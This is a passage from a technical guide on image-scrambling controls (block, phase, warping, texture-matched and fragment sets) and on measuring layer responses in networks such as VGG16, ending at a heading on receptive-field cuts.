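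Jittering takes almost no effort and should be used in every block series. Grid lines are probably the best control for the two coarser grids. At 7 pixels no control is satisfactory, and an early layer's response may depend more on the cuts than on the car. Shuffling the feature vectors inside the network avoids cutting the image.

### Phase scrambling

The Fourier transform gives two numbers for each of a picture's striped wave patterns (u, v): its amplitude A, which is how strong the stripes are, and its phase φ, which is where they lie. Together they form one complex number:

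F(u, v) = A(u, v) · e^(iφ(u, v))

Phase scrambling changes only φ. The steps here follow *phasescrambleanyim* (Hebart, 2009), a short MATLAB function.

1. Fill a 224 × 224 grid with random real numbers, take its Fourier transform and keep only the phases, θ(u, v).
2. Set θ(0, 0) to zero, so that the average brightness does not change.
3. Transform each colour channel of the picture and add θ to its phases, which gives A · e^(i(φ + θ)).
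4. Invert the transform and keep the real part.

The random phases come from a random image instead of being drawn directly because the scrambled image must have real pixel values. In the transform of a real image, the phase at (−u, −v) is always the negative of the phase at (u, v). Phases from a random real image have this symmetry too, so adding them to the original phases preserves it and the inverse transform is real. *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception* gives a formula that draws the angles from a uniform distribution instead. It needs an extra condition because angles drawn independently would break the symmetry.

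The same offset θ has to be added to all three colour channels to preserve the relations between them. At the edge of a red door, for example, the red channel changes while the other two change differently or not at all. Separate offsets would give the scrambled car image false colours, and colour-sensitive units would respond to them.

#### Partial scrambling

To produce graded levels of scrambling, Hebart's function multiplies θ by a factor p between 0 and 1 before adding it. At p = 0.5, each wave pattern moves by at most a quarter of its cycle in either direction.

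The correlation between the original and scrambled pictures falls unevenly as p increases. If the offsets are spread evenly between −pπ and +pπ, the expected correlation is sin(pπ)/(pπ), which is 0.90 at p = 0.25, 0.64 at 0.5, 0.30 at 0.75 and zero at 1. An experimenter who wants even steps in correlation (0.75, 0.5 and 0.25) can set p to about 0.41, 0.60 and 0.79. *Phase noise and the classification of natural images* (2006) found that viewers categorising animals at a glance were still right 75% of the time with phase noise of up to 120° either way (p = 0.67). In *Measuring perceived differences in surface texture*, Emrith, Chantler and colleagues found that the perceived change in surface textures followed an S-shaped curve as they randomised the phases.

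Another method blends the original phases with random ones. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* describes a series with 75, 50, 25 and 0% of the original phase. Because phases are angles, their plain average can be misleading. The plain average of 170° and −170° is 0°, although the two angles are only 20° apart and their midpoint is 180°. Plain averaging clusters too many phases around zero, so the waves line up at the corner of the image where the transform has its origin and produce a spurious spot there. Adding a scaled offset instead avoids this problem.

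#### What phase scrambling does to edges and contrast

Phase scrambling removes much more than the object, although it looks like the cleaner control because it keeps the average brightness and overall contrast and adds no cuts.

An edge is a place where waves of many wavelengths line up, and randomizing their phases breaks this alignment. *Two-Dimensional Hermite Filters Simplify the Description of High-Order Statistics of Natural Images* describes the result as effectively Gaussian noise with the power spectrum of the original. An edge filter gives moderate outputs nearly everywhere in the scrambled image, whereas in a photograph its outputs are near zero in most places and very large in a few.

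That can change a layer's average response for reasons unrelated to objects, even if the layer contains only edge filters. Suppose a filter's outputs approximately follow a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak with long tails) for the photograph and a normal distribution with the same variance for the scramble. After rectification, the average output is 0.35 standard deviations for the photograph and 0.40 for the scramble, a rise of 13%. A filter with a high threshold would respond less to the scramble, since only the rare strong edges of the photograph would exceed the threshold.

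Scrambling also spreads contrast across the frame. If the car fills half of the picture and the rest is blank, full scrambling fills the blank half with cloud-like texture and roughly halves the variance where the car was. A layer's average over all positions then combines gains at the edge of the frame with losses in the middle. The borders can cause a smaller artefact. The Fourier transform treats the image as a tile that repeats in all directions, so a bright left edge next to a dark right edge counts as a strong vertical line, and scrambling spreads its energy across the picture as faint stripes. A uniform background or a gradual fade to grey at the borders prevents this.

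Some of the new pixel values will fall outside the normal range of 0 to 1. Researchers who show the pictures on a screen have to bring these values back into range, and every way of doing so alters the image a little.

- Hebart offers cutting off the extreme values or squeezing the whole range, and warns that rescaling can change brightness or contrast. Starting with pictures that run only from about 0.1 to 0.9 can prevent the problem.
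- The 7T dataset's phase series starts from pictures at half contrast, and its makers had to clip very little.
- *Localizing evoked and induced responses to faces using magnetoencephalography* reports a linear rescaling of every scrambled face.
- *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* describes histogram matching after the scramble, which adjusts the distribution of pixel values to a target. This restores the range but disturbs the amplitudes slightly.

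A network accepts any number as a pixel value, so the simplest approach is to leave out-of-range values unchanged and never save the images in an ordinary 8-bit format, which would clip those values without warning. If people will also view the images, halving the contrast of the originals before scrambling is the safest choice.

#### Scrambling inside windows

Running the procedure separately in each window of a grid, as Coggan and colleagues did, keeps the contrast roughly where it was in the image. Their eight-by-eight grid would divide a 224-pixel image into 28-pixel windows.

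Smaller windows damage the image less because their contents have less room to move. This is the opposite of block scrambling, where smaller squares do more damage. A window of one pixel would leave the image intact. Seams also appear at the window borders, so jittering helps here as well.

### Warping instead of scrambling

In 2014, Stojanoski and Cusack proposed diffeomorphic warping as a replacement for phase scrambling. A diffeomorphic warp is smooth and reversible. It bends the picture without tearing or folding it, so neighbouring points remain neighbours. *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup* compares it to randomly stretching and squeezing a rubber sheet.

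1. Add up a few broad two-dimensional cosine waves with random phases and amplitudes. The sum gives a horizontal displacement for every pixel. Make a second sum for the vertical displacement.
2. Scale both fields so that one step moves the pixels only slightly.
3. Apply the same displacement again and again, saving the picture after, say, 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps.

Khodami's *Diffeomorphic* provides a Python version, with an example that uses a maximum distortion of 80 and 20 steps. *Robust encoding of natural stimuli by neuronal response sequences* reports the same settings for pictures up to 500 pixels wide. A 224-pixel image needs a smaller distortion to look similarly scrambled. For work with networks, diffy-ml's *warping.warp* has PyTorch functions that set the warp's strength and the finest wave it may contain.

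Each resampling blurs the picture slightly, and after twenty steps the blur is noticeable. It is better to add up the displacements first and sample the original once. A warp also makes stretched regions coarser and squeezed regions finer, so it does not preserve the power spectrum exactly.

Freud and colleagues compared warping with block scrambling in two groups of eleven people. One group saw objects cut into 4, 16, 64 and 256 squares, and the other saw objects after 1, 2, 4 and 8 warping steps. Warped pictures were more similar to the originals, pixel by pixel, than block-scrambled ones (0.87 against 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1), but people recognised the warped pictures less often at the three strongest levels. Despite this, the response on the lateral surface of the ventral stream hardly changed with warping, but fell steadily with block scrambling.

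Freud and colleagues conclude that this region responds to the presence of a well-defined shape, whether or not anyone can tell what it is. The comparison is imperfect because the block group saw every object at all levels of scrambling, which may have helped them name it, and because warping preserved uniform texture and clear borders as well as shape. Still, the result suggests that much of the loss in a block series could come from breaking up a coherent figure rather than from losing a car in particular.

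Warping distorts the parts of an image but largely keeps their arrangement. The wheels of a warped car, for example, are no longer round but are still below the windows. So if a layer responds less to warped images, this cannot show that the layer depends on how parts are arranged.

### Texture-matched scrambles

Block scrambling keeps patches of the photograph, and phase scrambling keeps only its spectrum. Texture synthesis falls between the two. Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli published the standard method in 2000. It describes a picture by the outputs of filters much like those of V1, at several scales and orientations. Echavarria and colleagues, who used four of each, obtained 2,457 numbers for every image, in five groups:

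- the distribution of pixel values;
- periodicity, or how well the picture matches a shifted copy of itself;
- the energy at each scale and orientation;
- correlations between the magnitudes of filter outputs at different scales and orientations, which are high where, for example, edges of two orientations tend to meet in corners;
- correlations between phases at different scales, which help to distinguish a sharp edge from a thin line.

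The method starts with random noise, computes the same statistics for it, and adjusts its pixels in small steps until the statistics match those of the photograph. Different starting noise gives a different image with the same statistics. Each image has pieces of edge, corners and grain like those of the original, but in new places and without any cuts. A photograph of gravel still looks like gravel after scrambling, while a photograph of a car becomes a jumble of car-like curves and glints.

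The averages are taken over the whole image, so a car on a blank background gives a mixture of car and background. Echavarria's group avoided this by synthesising the texture inside a blob. To make the blob's border, they measured the distance from the object's centre to its outline in 360 directions and phase-scrambled that list of distances. The resulting border had the same general waviness as the original outline but a different shape. In a test with four possible names for each picture, people identified the intact objects 93% of the time and did no better than chance with the synthetic ones.

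The method's filters come from outside the network under test. This is an advantage because an image matched to the network's own features would automatically produce the same response in some layers. The match is never perfect, so the experimenter should check how much difference remains after the last adjustment. A badly matched image can lower a deep layer's response for trivial reasons. The standard method handles only greyscale, so the intact pictures must be grey too.

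#### A graded series

A graded series of scrambled images can be modelled on Lieber's continuum between photographs and textures, by matching the statistics within overlapping regions and enlarging the regions at each step so that features can move further. Regions 56, 112 and 224 pixels wide would suit a network. Much smaller regions are of little use. A region 28 pixels wide has only 784 pixels, far fewer than the 2,457 statistics in the full set, so matching all of them would more or less reproduce the original.

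A second continuum starts at the naturalistic texture, where this one ends, and runs to noise with random phases. Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024) used it in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*. Going from photograph to texture removes the large-scale arrangement, and going from texture to noise removes the local combinations of edges. An experimenter who uses both continua can find out which loss a layer responds to. A layer that detects corners but not cars should respond about equally to the photograph and the texture, and less to the noise.

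### Smooth and textured surfaces

Cutting up a picture also changes how its surfaces look. A smooth white mug becomes many small patches of contrast, rather like gravel. Echavarria's group asked whether this change alone could explain why object areas respond less to scrambled pictures.

They computed the Portilla–Simoncelli statistics for 32 intact objects and for the same objects shuffled on a 32 × 32 grid, and averaged each set. The line between the two averages serves as a scale. If s is the average for the scrambled pictures and m the average for the intact ones, a new image with statistics x has the score

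(x − s) · (m − s) / |m − s|²

which is 0 at the scrambled average and 1 at the intact average. They then scored 300 other objects, all of them intact. The 16 with the highest scores turned out to have smooth surfaces and the 16 with the lowest had textured ones, a difference that five people confirmed by eye.

Twelve people saw both sets in a scanner. The lateral occipital region responded 18% less to the textured objects than to the smooth ones, while V1 responded about 80% more. None of the pictures had been scrambled, and a separate test found no significant difference in how well people recognised the two sets. Yet the results look like a scrambling gradient, with early areas responding more to the textured objects and a later area responding more to the smooth ones.

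The two sets contained different objects, so shape might have played a part, but a further experiment largely rules this out. Fifteen people looked at computer-generated faces that were identical except for freckles. The freckles raised the V1 response and lowered the lateral occipital response by roughly 14%. The synthetic textures had a similar effect. Those made from scrambled objects produced a 33% weaker lateral occipital response than those made from intact objects, although people could not identify either kind.

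This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a block-scrambling curve as evidence about arrangement, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The textures made from intact objects still produced a response 30% below the response to the objects themselves. Echavarria and colleagues suggest that statistics the method leaves out might account for the gap, but the loss of shape could account for it just as well. They also located the region by its preference for intact over grid-scrambled objects. If smoothness contributes to that preference, choosing voxels this way would favour ones that respond to smoothness.

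A network's deep layers may instead respond more to textured surfaces. Block scrambling would then raise their response for reasons unrelated to arrangement and hide a real loss, so it makes sense to measure the effect rather than assume its direction. The experimenter can score every picture on the intact–scrambled scale and add a set of intact objects, some smooth and some textured. If a layer's responses to the smooth and textured objects differ as much as its responses to intact and scrambled pictures, the scrambling result is weak evidence about composition.

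### Fragment sets

All the methods described so far damage the parts, change the surface, or do both. Fragment recombination is meant to change only where the parts are, but doing it properly takes more manual work.

1. Choose pieces that follow the object's own parts, such as a wheel, a door and a window, and outline each by hand. A fixed grid would cut through them.
2. Cut out every piece whole, with a margin of a few pixels, and soften its border slightly.
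3. Make the reference image by placing the pieces on a uniform grey canvas in their original order, with small gaps between them.
4. Make the rearranged images by exchanging the positions of the pieces. Keep their size, orientation and number the same.
5. Make one image of each piece alone, in every position that it takes in the other images.

The reference in step 3 matters most. If the experimenter compares the rearranged pieces with the original photograph, the two images differ in their gaps, borders and amount of grey as well as in arrangement. Using the cut-out pieces in their original positions as the reference gives both images these flaws equally. Filling the gaps with matching paint looks more natural than plain grey, but grey is safer because matching filler has to change with the arrangement. For example, the gap between a door and a window needs different filler from the gap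 between a door and a wheel.

Pieces should also swap places with others of about the same size, so that the same areas of the canvas stay covered. Putting a large door where a small window was would change the outline of the whole. It helps to keep the arrangement compact, because a unit will respond less if one wheel falls outside its receptive field, whether or not the unit depends on the order of the pieces.

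VGG16's five pooling layers give it a total stride of 32 pixels, so a piece that moves by a multiple of 32 pixels lines up with the pooling windows exactly as before. Away from the image border, a unit whose receptive field contained only that piece has a counterpart at the new position that responds identically. If every piece has a wide enough grey margin, this also holds for units that cover one piece and some grey. Any change in a layer's average must then come from units whose fields include two or more pieces or reach the image border, and those are the units that could depend on arrangement.

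Even a carefully made set has limits. The experimenter decides what counts as a part of the car, but the network may rely on other parts, such as the junction between a wheel and its arch, which step 2 destroys in every image. Cut-outs on grey also differ from the photographs the network trained on, so its response to the reference may already be low, leaving little room for a further drop. Finally, rearranging the pieces turns a familiar object into an unlikely one. Visual anagrams avoid this last problem because their pieces form one recognisable object in one arrangement and a different one in another.

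### Which series answers which question

The table assumes that the experimenter compares each scrambled image with a reference that has the same grid lines, blur or gaps.

| Series | What changes | Question it can answer | Main artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block scrambling of the whole frame | The size of the largest patch left whole | How large an intact patch does the layer's response require? | New straight edges and a more textured surface |
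| Block scrambling within quarters | Small features, with the rough layout kept | Does the loss come from damaged parts even when the layout survives? | New straight edges |
| Global phase scrambling | The alignment of waves across the picture | Does the response depend on more than the power spectrum? | Contrast spreads into the background |
| Windowed phase scrambling | The alignment of waves within each window | Does the response depend on edges when the rough outline is fixed? | Seams at the window borders |
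| Diffeomorphic warping | The shape of contours and parts | Does the response depend on a particular shape or on any coherent figure? | Blur from resampling |
| Photograph to matched texture | How far local features can move | Does the response depend on arrangement beyond local statistics? | An incomplete match |
| Matched texture to noise | Correlations between edge filters | Does the response depend on local combinations of edges? | Sparse edges disappear |
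| Smooth and textured intact objects | The surface | Could texture alone produce the gradient? | Differences in shape between the two sets |
| Fragment recombination | The positions of whole parts | Does the response depend on how the parts are arranged? | Parts that leave the receptive field |

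## Measuring each layer's response

A network is much easier to record from than a brain because it gives an exact number for every unit and every image. The difficult part is reducing those numbers to one per layer. VGG16 has about 800,000 units after its first pooling step and 25,000 after its last, and two reasonable ways of averaging them can give opposite gradients across the layers.

### Three things that "response" can mean

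Mean activation, the average response of a layer's units, is the nearest equivalent of the overall fMRI response in the 1998 study. Pattern similarity is the correlation, across units, between the responses to an intact image and to its scrambled version. Category readout is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the image's category from the layer's responses.

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the responses of an imaginary layer with two units. The first unit prefers cars and the second prefers lorries.

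| Effect of scrambling | Car | Lorry | Mean activation | Pattern | Category readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact images) | 10, 2 | 2, 10 | 6 | – | Perfect |
| Halves every response | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 3 | Same proportions | Perfect |
| Evens out the responses | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6 | Lost | Chance |
| Swaps the two units | 2, 10 | 10, 2 | 6 | Reversed | Perfect if retrained on scrambles, otherwise always wrong |

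The evened-out case resembles Lieber's results in V4, where scrambling impaired discrimination but left the average response unchanged. The fuller account, *Responses of neurons in macaque V4 to object and texture images*, gives a likely reason, which is that the neurons had a greater dynamic range for photographs, so their responses to different photographs differed more. Rust and DiCarlo's scrambling result also concerns discrimination, so it does not imply that average firing fell in the inferior temporal cortex.

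Scrambling can also change overall response strength without removing category preferences. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) tested face-selective neurons with objects that happen to look like faces. Cutting the pictures into quadrants and shuffling them affected response strength regardless of what the pictures showed. The experimenters therefore compared scrambled face-like objects with scrambled ordinary objects, not with intact ones. The neurons still clearly preferred the face-like objects, though less strongly than when the pictures were intact.

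#### Pattern similarity

Some units respond strongly to almost every image, which makes the patterns for any two images look alike. Coggan and colleagues dealt with the same problem in voxels by subtracting each voxel's average over all conditions before correlating the patterns, and this also works for units.

Block scrambling also moves patches to new positions. If an experimenter correlates the maps position by position, an early layer will show very low similarity even when every filter responds to the same patches as before. Deep maps are coarser and may change less, so early layers could wrongly appear more sensitive to scrambling than deep ones. Averaging each filter's responses over all positions before comparing them avoids this.

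A correlation also needs a reference point. In brain data this can be the limit set by noise, which *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties* (2016) estimated from odd and even trials. A network has no such noise, so its responses to the same image always correlate perfectly. More useful reference points are the average correlation between responses to different intact cars, and between responses to intact cars and other objects.

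#### Category readout

Training a classifier on intact images and testing it on scrambled ones measures whether category information survives in the same form, while training and testing on scrambled images measures whether it survives in any form. A classifier can also be trained to distinguish intact images from scrambled ones. Its accuracy rises when scrambling changes the responses more, but it does not indicate how much category information is left. *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* (2024) used this last kind of classifier and reached 77% accuracy in the mouse's V1 and 81% in a higher area, LM.

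The classifier must be tested on pictures it was not trained on. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) points out that a linear classifier with 100 inputs can always separate 100 data points perfectly, even if they are pure noise. The number of inputs must also match across layers. After averaging over positions, VGG16 gives 64 numbers per image at its first pooling step and 512 at its last, so the classifier trained on the deeper layer has an advantage. Repeatedly drawing 64 filters at random from every layer removes this advantage.

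### The scrambling index and the modulation index

Most scrambling tests use mean activation and express the loss with one of two formulas. The scrambling index comes from brain imaging:

S = (R_scrambled − R_blank) / (R_intact − R_blank)

R_scrambled is the response to the most scrambled images and R_blank the response to an empty screen. An S of 1 means no loss, and 0 means that scrambled images produce no more response than the blank. The modulation index needs no blank:

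M = (R_intact − R_scrambled) / (R_intact + R_scrambled)

M runs from 1 (a response only to intact images) through 0 (no difference) to −1 (a response only to scrambled images). When the blank response is zero, M = (1 − S)/(1 + S), so a layer whose response halves when images are scrambled has an M of 0.33. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* (Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz, 2020) uses the same formula to compare synthetic textures with noise.

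For a network, the blank is a uniform grey image. It still produces some response, because each filter adds a constant (its bias) to its output. Some units respond more to grey than to photographs. If such a unit has a response of 3 to the blank, 2 to intact images and 1 to scrambled ones, S is (1 − 3)/(2 − 3) = 2, as if scrambling had doubled the response when it actually halved it.

#### Negative values

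A unit's output can be negative before rectification, and then M has no fixed limits. A fall from 2 to −1 gives an M of 3, a fall from 1 to −1 gives a division by zero, and a fall from −1 to −3 gives −0.5, which wrongly indicates a preference for scrambled images. Laskar and colleagues tried to match second-layer units to recordings from V2. The match was poor just after the convolution, which they attribute to negative values, and much better after rectification.

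Researchers who record from brains have a similar problem after subtracting a baseline. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* (2024) plots values above 1 as 1 and values below −1 as −1. This tidies the graph, but it makes a meaningless value of 3 look like perfect selectivity. In a network, measuring responses after rectification is simpler.

#### Units that are almost always silent

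A unit that falls from 0.02 to 0 has an M of 1, the same as a unit that falls from 20 to 0. A unit that never responds has no index. Laskar and colleagues kept only the 432 of 512 units that responded to all 15 of their kinds of texture. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (2026) excludes estimates when the two responses add up to less than 0.1, or when the confidence interval is too wide.

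Rules for excluding unresponsive units can distort a comparison between layers. Deep units often respond to only a few categories, so a rule that drops any unit unresponsive to one category would remove the most selective ones. It is safer to drop only units that respond to no image, intact or scrambled, and to report how many each layer loses.

#### Alternatives to a ratio

The measure d′ divides the difference between two average responses by their pooled standard deviation, so it works with negative values. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* reports average d′ values for textures versus noise of −0.07 in V1, 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4. A rank-based index, like the one in *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons* (2025), takes the probability that a randomly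 chosen intact image gives a larger response than a randomly chosen scrambled one, subtracts 0.5 and doubles the result.

Both d′ and the rank-based index understate the effect of scrambling on units that respond to a single category. Suppose a unit's response is 10 to cars and 0 to nine other categories, and scrambling eliminates its response to cars. M is 1, but d′ is 0.47 and the rank-based index is 0.10, because the unit never responded to nine tenths of the images. If deep layers contain more such units, either measure could hide a real gradient across layers.

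### Averaging before or after dividing

Suppose scrambling lowers unit A's response from 10 to 8 and unit B's from 1 to 0.2. Adding the responses before dividing gives a pooled ratio of 8.2/11 = 0.75, while averaging the two units' ratios, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.50. The pooled modulation index is 2.8/19.2 = 0.15, while averaging the two units' indices, 0.11 and 0.67, gives 0.39.

Both calculations are correct. Pooling weights each unit by the size of its response, so A largely determines the result, while averaging the ratios weights A and B equally. In the table, these two units are in the middle layer of a three-layer network.

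| Layer | Unit A | Unit B | Pooled ratio | Mean ratio | Pooled M | Mean M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 → 7.5 | 1 → 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 10 → 8 | 1 → 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 10 → 5 | 1 → 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The mean ratio changes steeply between layers 1 and 2 and stays flat between layers 2 and 3, while the pooled ratio does the reverse. The mean modulation index suggests that layer 3 is less sensitive to scrambling than layer 2. In real networks, the risk of such disagreement between measures is greatest where quiet units become more common with depth.

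Published studies differ on whether to average before or after computing the index. Laskar and colleagues computed M for each unit and then averaged. *Mesoscale functional organization and connectivity of color, disparity, and naturalistic texture* (2025) averaged the fMRI response over a whole region before computing its index for textures and noise. An fMRI study has little alternative, since every voxel already pools many neurons, so a network value meant for comparison with fMRI should be pooled too. Pooling also helps keep the index within its proper range, which is the reason *Low and high frequency intracranial neural signals match* (2022) gives for averaging over electrode contacts first.

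The drawback of pooling is that it depends on the size of each unit's response, which is partly arbitrary. In a network without normalisation layers, one can multiply a filter's weights and bias by ten and divide the next layer's weights on that filter by ten. Rectification preserves the factor, so the network labels every image exactly as before. But if unit B is scaled up this way, its response falls from 10 to 2 when the image is scrambled, and the pooled ratio becomes 0.50 instead of 0.75.

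A good compromise is to divide each unit's responses by its average response to a large, separate set of ordinary photographs before pooling. *Single-cell selectivity and functional architecture of human lateral occipital complex* (2019) similarly divides each human neuron's response by its average firing rate in its best condition. The raw pooled ratio is also worth reporting, because a large disagreement between the two measures shows that weakly responding units behave differently from strongly responding ones.

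### All units or selected ones

Researchers often want to study only the units that respond well to objects. If they choose those units using the same images they use to measure the loss, part of the measured loss comes from the choice itself.

Suppose that scrambling has no effect on a layer, and that its units' average responses to a small set of pictures follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Suppose also that each unit's average response to the scrambled pictures is a new, independent draw from the same distribution. The 10% of units that respond most to the intact pictures will average 3.3 on those pictures and 1 on the scrambled ones, an apparent loss of 70%. The loss is likely to grow with depth, because deeper units tend to respond to fewer pictures, so their averages depend more on which pictures are in the set. Selecting units by their response to the intact pictures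 could therefore make the loss increase from layer to layer even if scrambling had no effect.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how large such errors can be. They used a full set of brain scans to pick voxels that distinguished any two conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the category of an object and the viewer's task with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected voxels using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real scans, it dropped to chance for the task and to about 75% for the category. They also found that 42% of 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals in 2008 had at least one analysis that selected and tested on the same data in a way that could bias the result.

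A network's responses contain no measurement noise, but the choice of pictures has the same effect. The remedy is to select units with one set of photographs and measure the loss with another. Every scrambled version of a photograph should be in the same set as the original, and similar pictures should also stay together. When Laskar and colleagues tested their chosen units on new images of familiar textures, the error of the fit was 0.22, and it rose to 0.32 when they left out a whole family of textures.

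Testing a selected group of units on independent pictures does not make the group typical of its layer. Laskar and colleagues found 103 third-layer units that matched V2's preference for textures slightly better than the units they had picked from the second layer, although the third layer as a whole preferred noise. The main result should therefore cover all units, with results for any selected group as an addition.

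### Positions, borders and padding

Laskar and colleagues mostly used the central two-by-two positions of each feature map, and larger areas gave similar results. This works for textures, which look much the same everywhere, but it can fail badly with objects. If a car fills the middle half of an otherwise blank picture, a central edge unit always has part of the car in its receptive field when the picture is intact, but only about half the time after a shuffle. Its ratio would be near 0.50 even if the shuffle damaged no edges. Averaging over the whole map avoids this problem.

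Another option is to take the largest response in each map, which shows whether a feature is present anywhere. If scrambling destroys one of a car's two wheels, a wheel filter's average response falls by about half while its maximum stays the same. The average is the better default because it is closer to what fMRI measures.

Positions near the border need care because most networks surround each feature map with a ring of zeros, called padding, so that the filters can reach the edge. Border positions make up 2% of a 224 × 224 map but 49% of a 7 × 7 map. Padding affects more than these border positions, because its influence spreads inward from layer to layer. After VGG16's last pooling step, only the central position of the 49 has a theoretical receptive field that lies entirely inside the picture.

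Scrambling moves pieces of the object towards the border, where padding affects the response to them. Discarding border positions works in early layers but leaves almost no positions to measure in deep ones. A better solution is to place every image, intact or scrambled, inside the same wide grey frame and shuffle only the picture within it. The padding then lies next to the same grey in both versions.

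### Normalisation layers

AlexNet divides each unit's response by a quantity that grows with the responses of neighbouring filters at the same position. For a response a, the output is

a / (2 + 0.0001 × Σa²)^0.75

where the sum covers five filters, including the unit's own. If scrambling lowers all five from 100 to 80, the output stays at 23.2, and a loss of 20% disappears completely. With responses near 10, the division hardly changes the ratio. How much normalisation hides therefore depends on the strength of the responses, which can differ between layers. Measuring both before and after the normalisation step shows whether it matters.

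Laskar and colleagues found that measuring responses just before the normalisation step in the original network made almost no difference to the error of the fit to V2. When they retrained the network without normalisation, the error rose from 0.22 to 0.30, but this is a different experiment because retraining also changes the filters.

Many later networks instead use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each filter's output using an average and a spread stored during training. The shift makes many values negative, so the experimenter should compute the indices after the next rectification. The network must also be in evaluation mode. In training mode, it calculates the average and spread from each batch, so if a batch contained only scrambled images, the rescaling would hide much of the drop in response.

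### How many scrambles per picture

Two random shuffles of the same picture can produce different responses, so a single shuffle gives a noisy measure, but adding pictures usually reduces the noise more than adding shuffles. With N pictures and K shuffles of each, the variance of the average response is (p + q/K)/N, where p is the variance between pictures and q is the variance between shuffles of one picture. If p and q are equal, 100 pictures with five shuffles each give a variance of 0.012p, while 200 pictures with one shuffle each give 0.010p and require only 200 scrambled images instead of 500.

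A few shuffles per picture are still useful for checking how large q is. The responses to them should be averaged before any division, because dividing by a very small response can distort the ratio, as it does with near-silent units.

### Fitting a slope

Testing several levels of scrambling gives a response curve for each layer, which researchers often summarise as a slope. They should first divide each curve by that layer's response to the intact images, or a layer with larger raw responses will look steeper. Even after this, the choice of horizontal axis can change which layer is steeper. Here is an example with two invented layers, with responses as a share of the intact response.

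| Squares per side | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a square (pixels) | 224 | 56 | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| Layer P | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Layer Q | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Whether P or Q has the steeper slope depends on the horizontal axis. Fitting a straight line against the logarithm of the number of squares makes P steeper, with a drop of 0.053 each time the number of squares doubles, compared with 0.040 for Q. Fitting the line against the width of the squares makes Q steeper, at 0.18 per 100 pixels compared with 0.14 for P. Four of the five widths are between 7 and 56 pixels, so this second fit mostly compares the intact image with the average of all the scrambled ones.

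The logarithmic axis is better for calculating a slope because it spreads the points more evenly. (Using the logarithm of the width instead only reverses the slope's sign and doubles its size.) But no single slope describes the difference between P, whose response falls sharply but late, and Q, whose response drops at once and then levels off. The width at which the response first falls to a fixed level, such as 80%, is more informative about feature size. That width is 14 pixels for P and, by interpolation on the logarithmic axis, about 89 for Q. Layer Q needs much larger intact patches, even though P has the steeper logarithmic slope.

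### Uncertainty over pictures and training runs

Units are a poor basis for error bars. A feature map may hold thousands of them, but they share one filter and respond to overlapping parts of the same pictures, so treating them as independent makes the estimated error far too small. Laskar and colleagues drew 103 random units 10,000 times, which measures how much the result depends on the choice of units but not on the choice of pictures. This is useful for comparison with a recording of 103 neurons.

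To get a confidence interval, the experimenter can draw photographs at random with replacement, keeping each one together with all its scrambled versions, and recompute the whole gradient many times. Because every layer receives the same pictures, the interval should be for the difference between two layers. Separate error bars can overlap even when the difference is reliable.

Training the same design again with a different random seed, and so different starting weights, gives different filters, much as another participant has a different brain. An interval computed across pictures in one network therefore supports claims only about that network. Testing a claim about the design, or about the effect of training, requires several trained copies and several untrained ones, with each copy counted as one observation.

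### What to state when reporting a gradient

- The quantity measured (mean activation, pattern similarity or category readout) and the formula, including what served as the blank.
- The exact point in each layer, before or after rectification, pooling and normalisation.
- Whether the average over units came before or after the division, and how the units were scaled.
- Which units were left out of each layer, by what rule, and with which pictures.
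- Which positions were used, and how the images were framed against padding.
- The scrambling method, its controls, and the number of pictures and of scrambles per picture.
- The full curve for every layer, with the axis used for any slope.
- Intervals for the differences between layers, over pictures and over training runs.

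## What growing receptive fields alone predict

The receptive-field account gives numerical predictions, because the size of a receptive field and the width of the squares determine how often a cut between squares runs through the field. The calculations here are for VGG16 and a 224-pixel image. They use no photographs or trained weights, so if they predict a gradient across layers, finding that gradient in a network is not evidence that the network composes features.

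### Field size, layer by layer

The field starts at one pixel, and each layer widens it:

new size = old size + (filter width − 1) × product of earlier strides

The product of earlier strides is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring positions in the map that the filter reads. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) derives the rule in this form. Both that paper and *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), which introduced VGG16, call the theoretical receptive field the "effective receptive field".

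Simonyan and Zisserman used filters three pixels wide with a stride of 1, in blocks of two, two, three, three and three convolutions. A two-by-two pooling step with a stride of 2 follows each block. The receptive field grows from 1 to 3 to 5 pixels in the first block. The first pooling step adds one pixel and doubles the distance between neighboring positions, so the next two convolutions add four pixels each and the field reaches 14. The last convolutions of the remaining blocks have fields of 40, 92 and 196 pixels. The final pooling step increases the field to 212 pixels, which matches the value in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*.

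Most of this growth comes from the strides. All thirteen convolutional layers use filters three units wide, but the first adds 2 pixels to the field and the last adds 32. AlexNet begins with 11-pixel filters at a stride of 4 and already has a field of 51 pixels at its second convolution. Laskar and colleagues included a VGG network in their texture study as a comparison whose receptive fields grow more slowly.

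### How often a cut runs through a field

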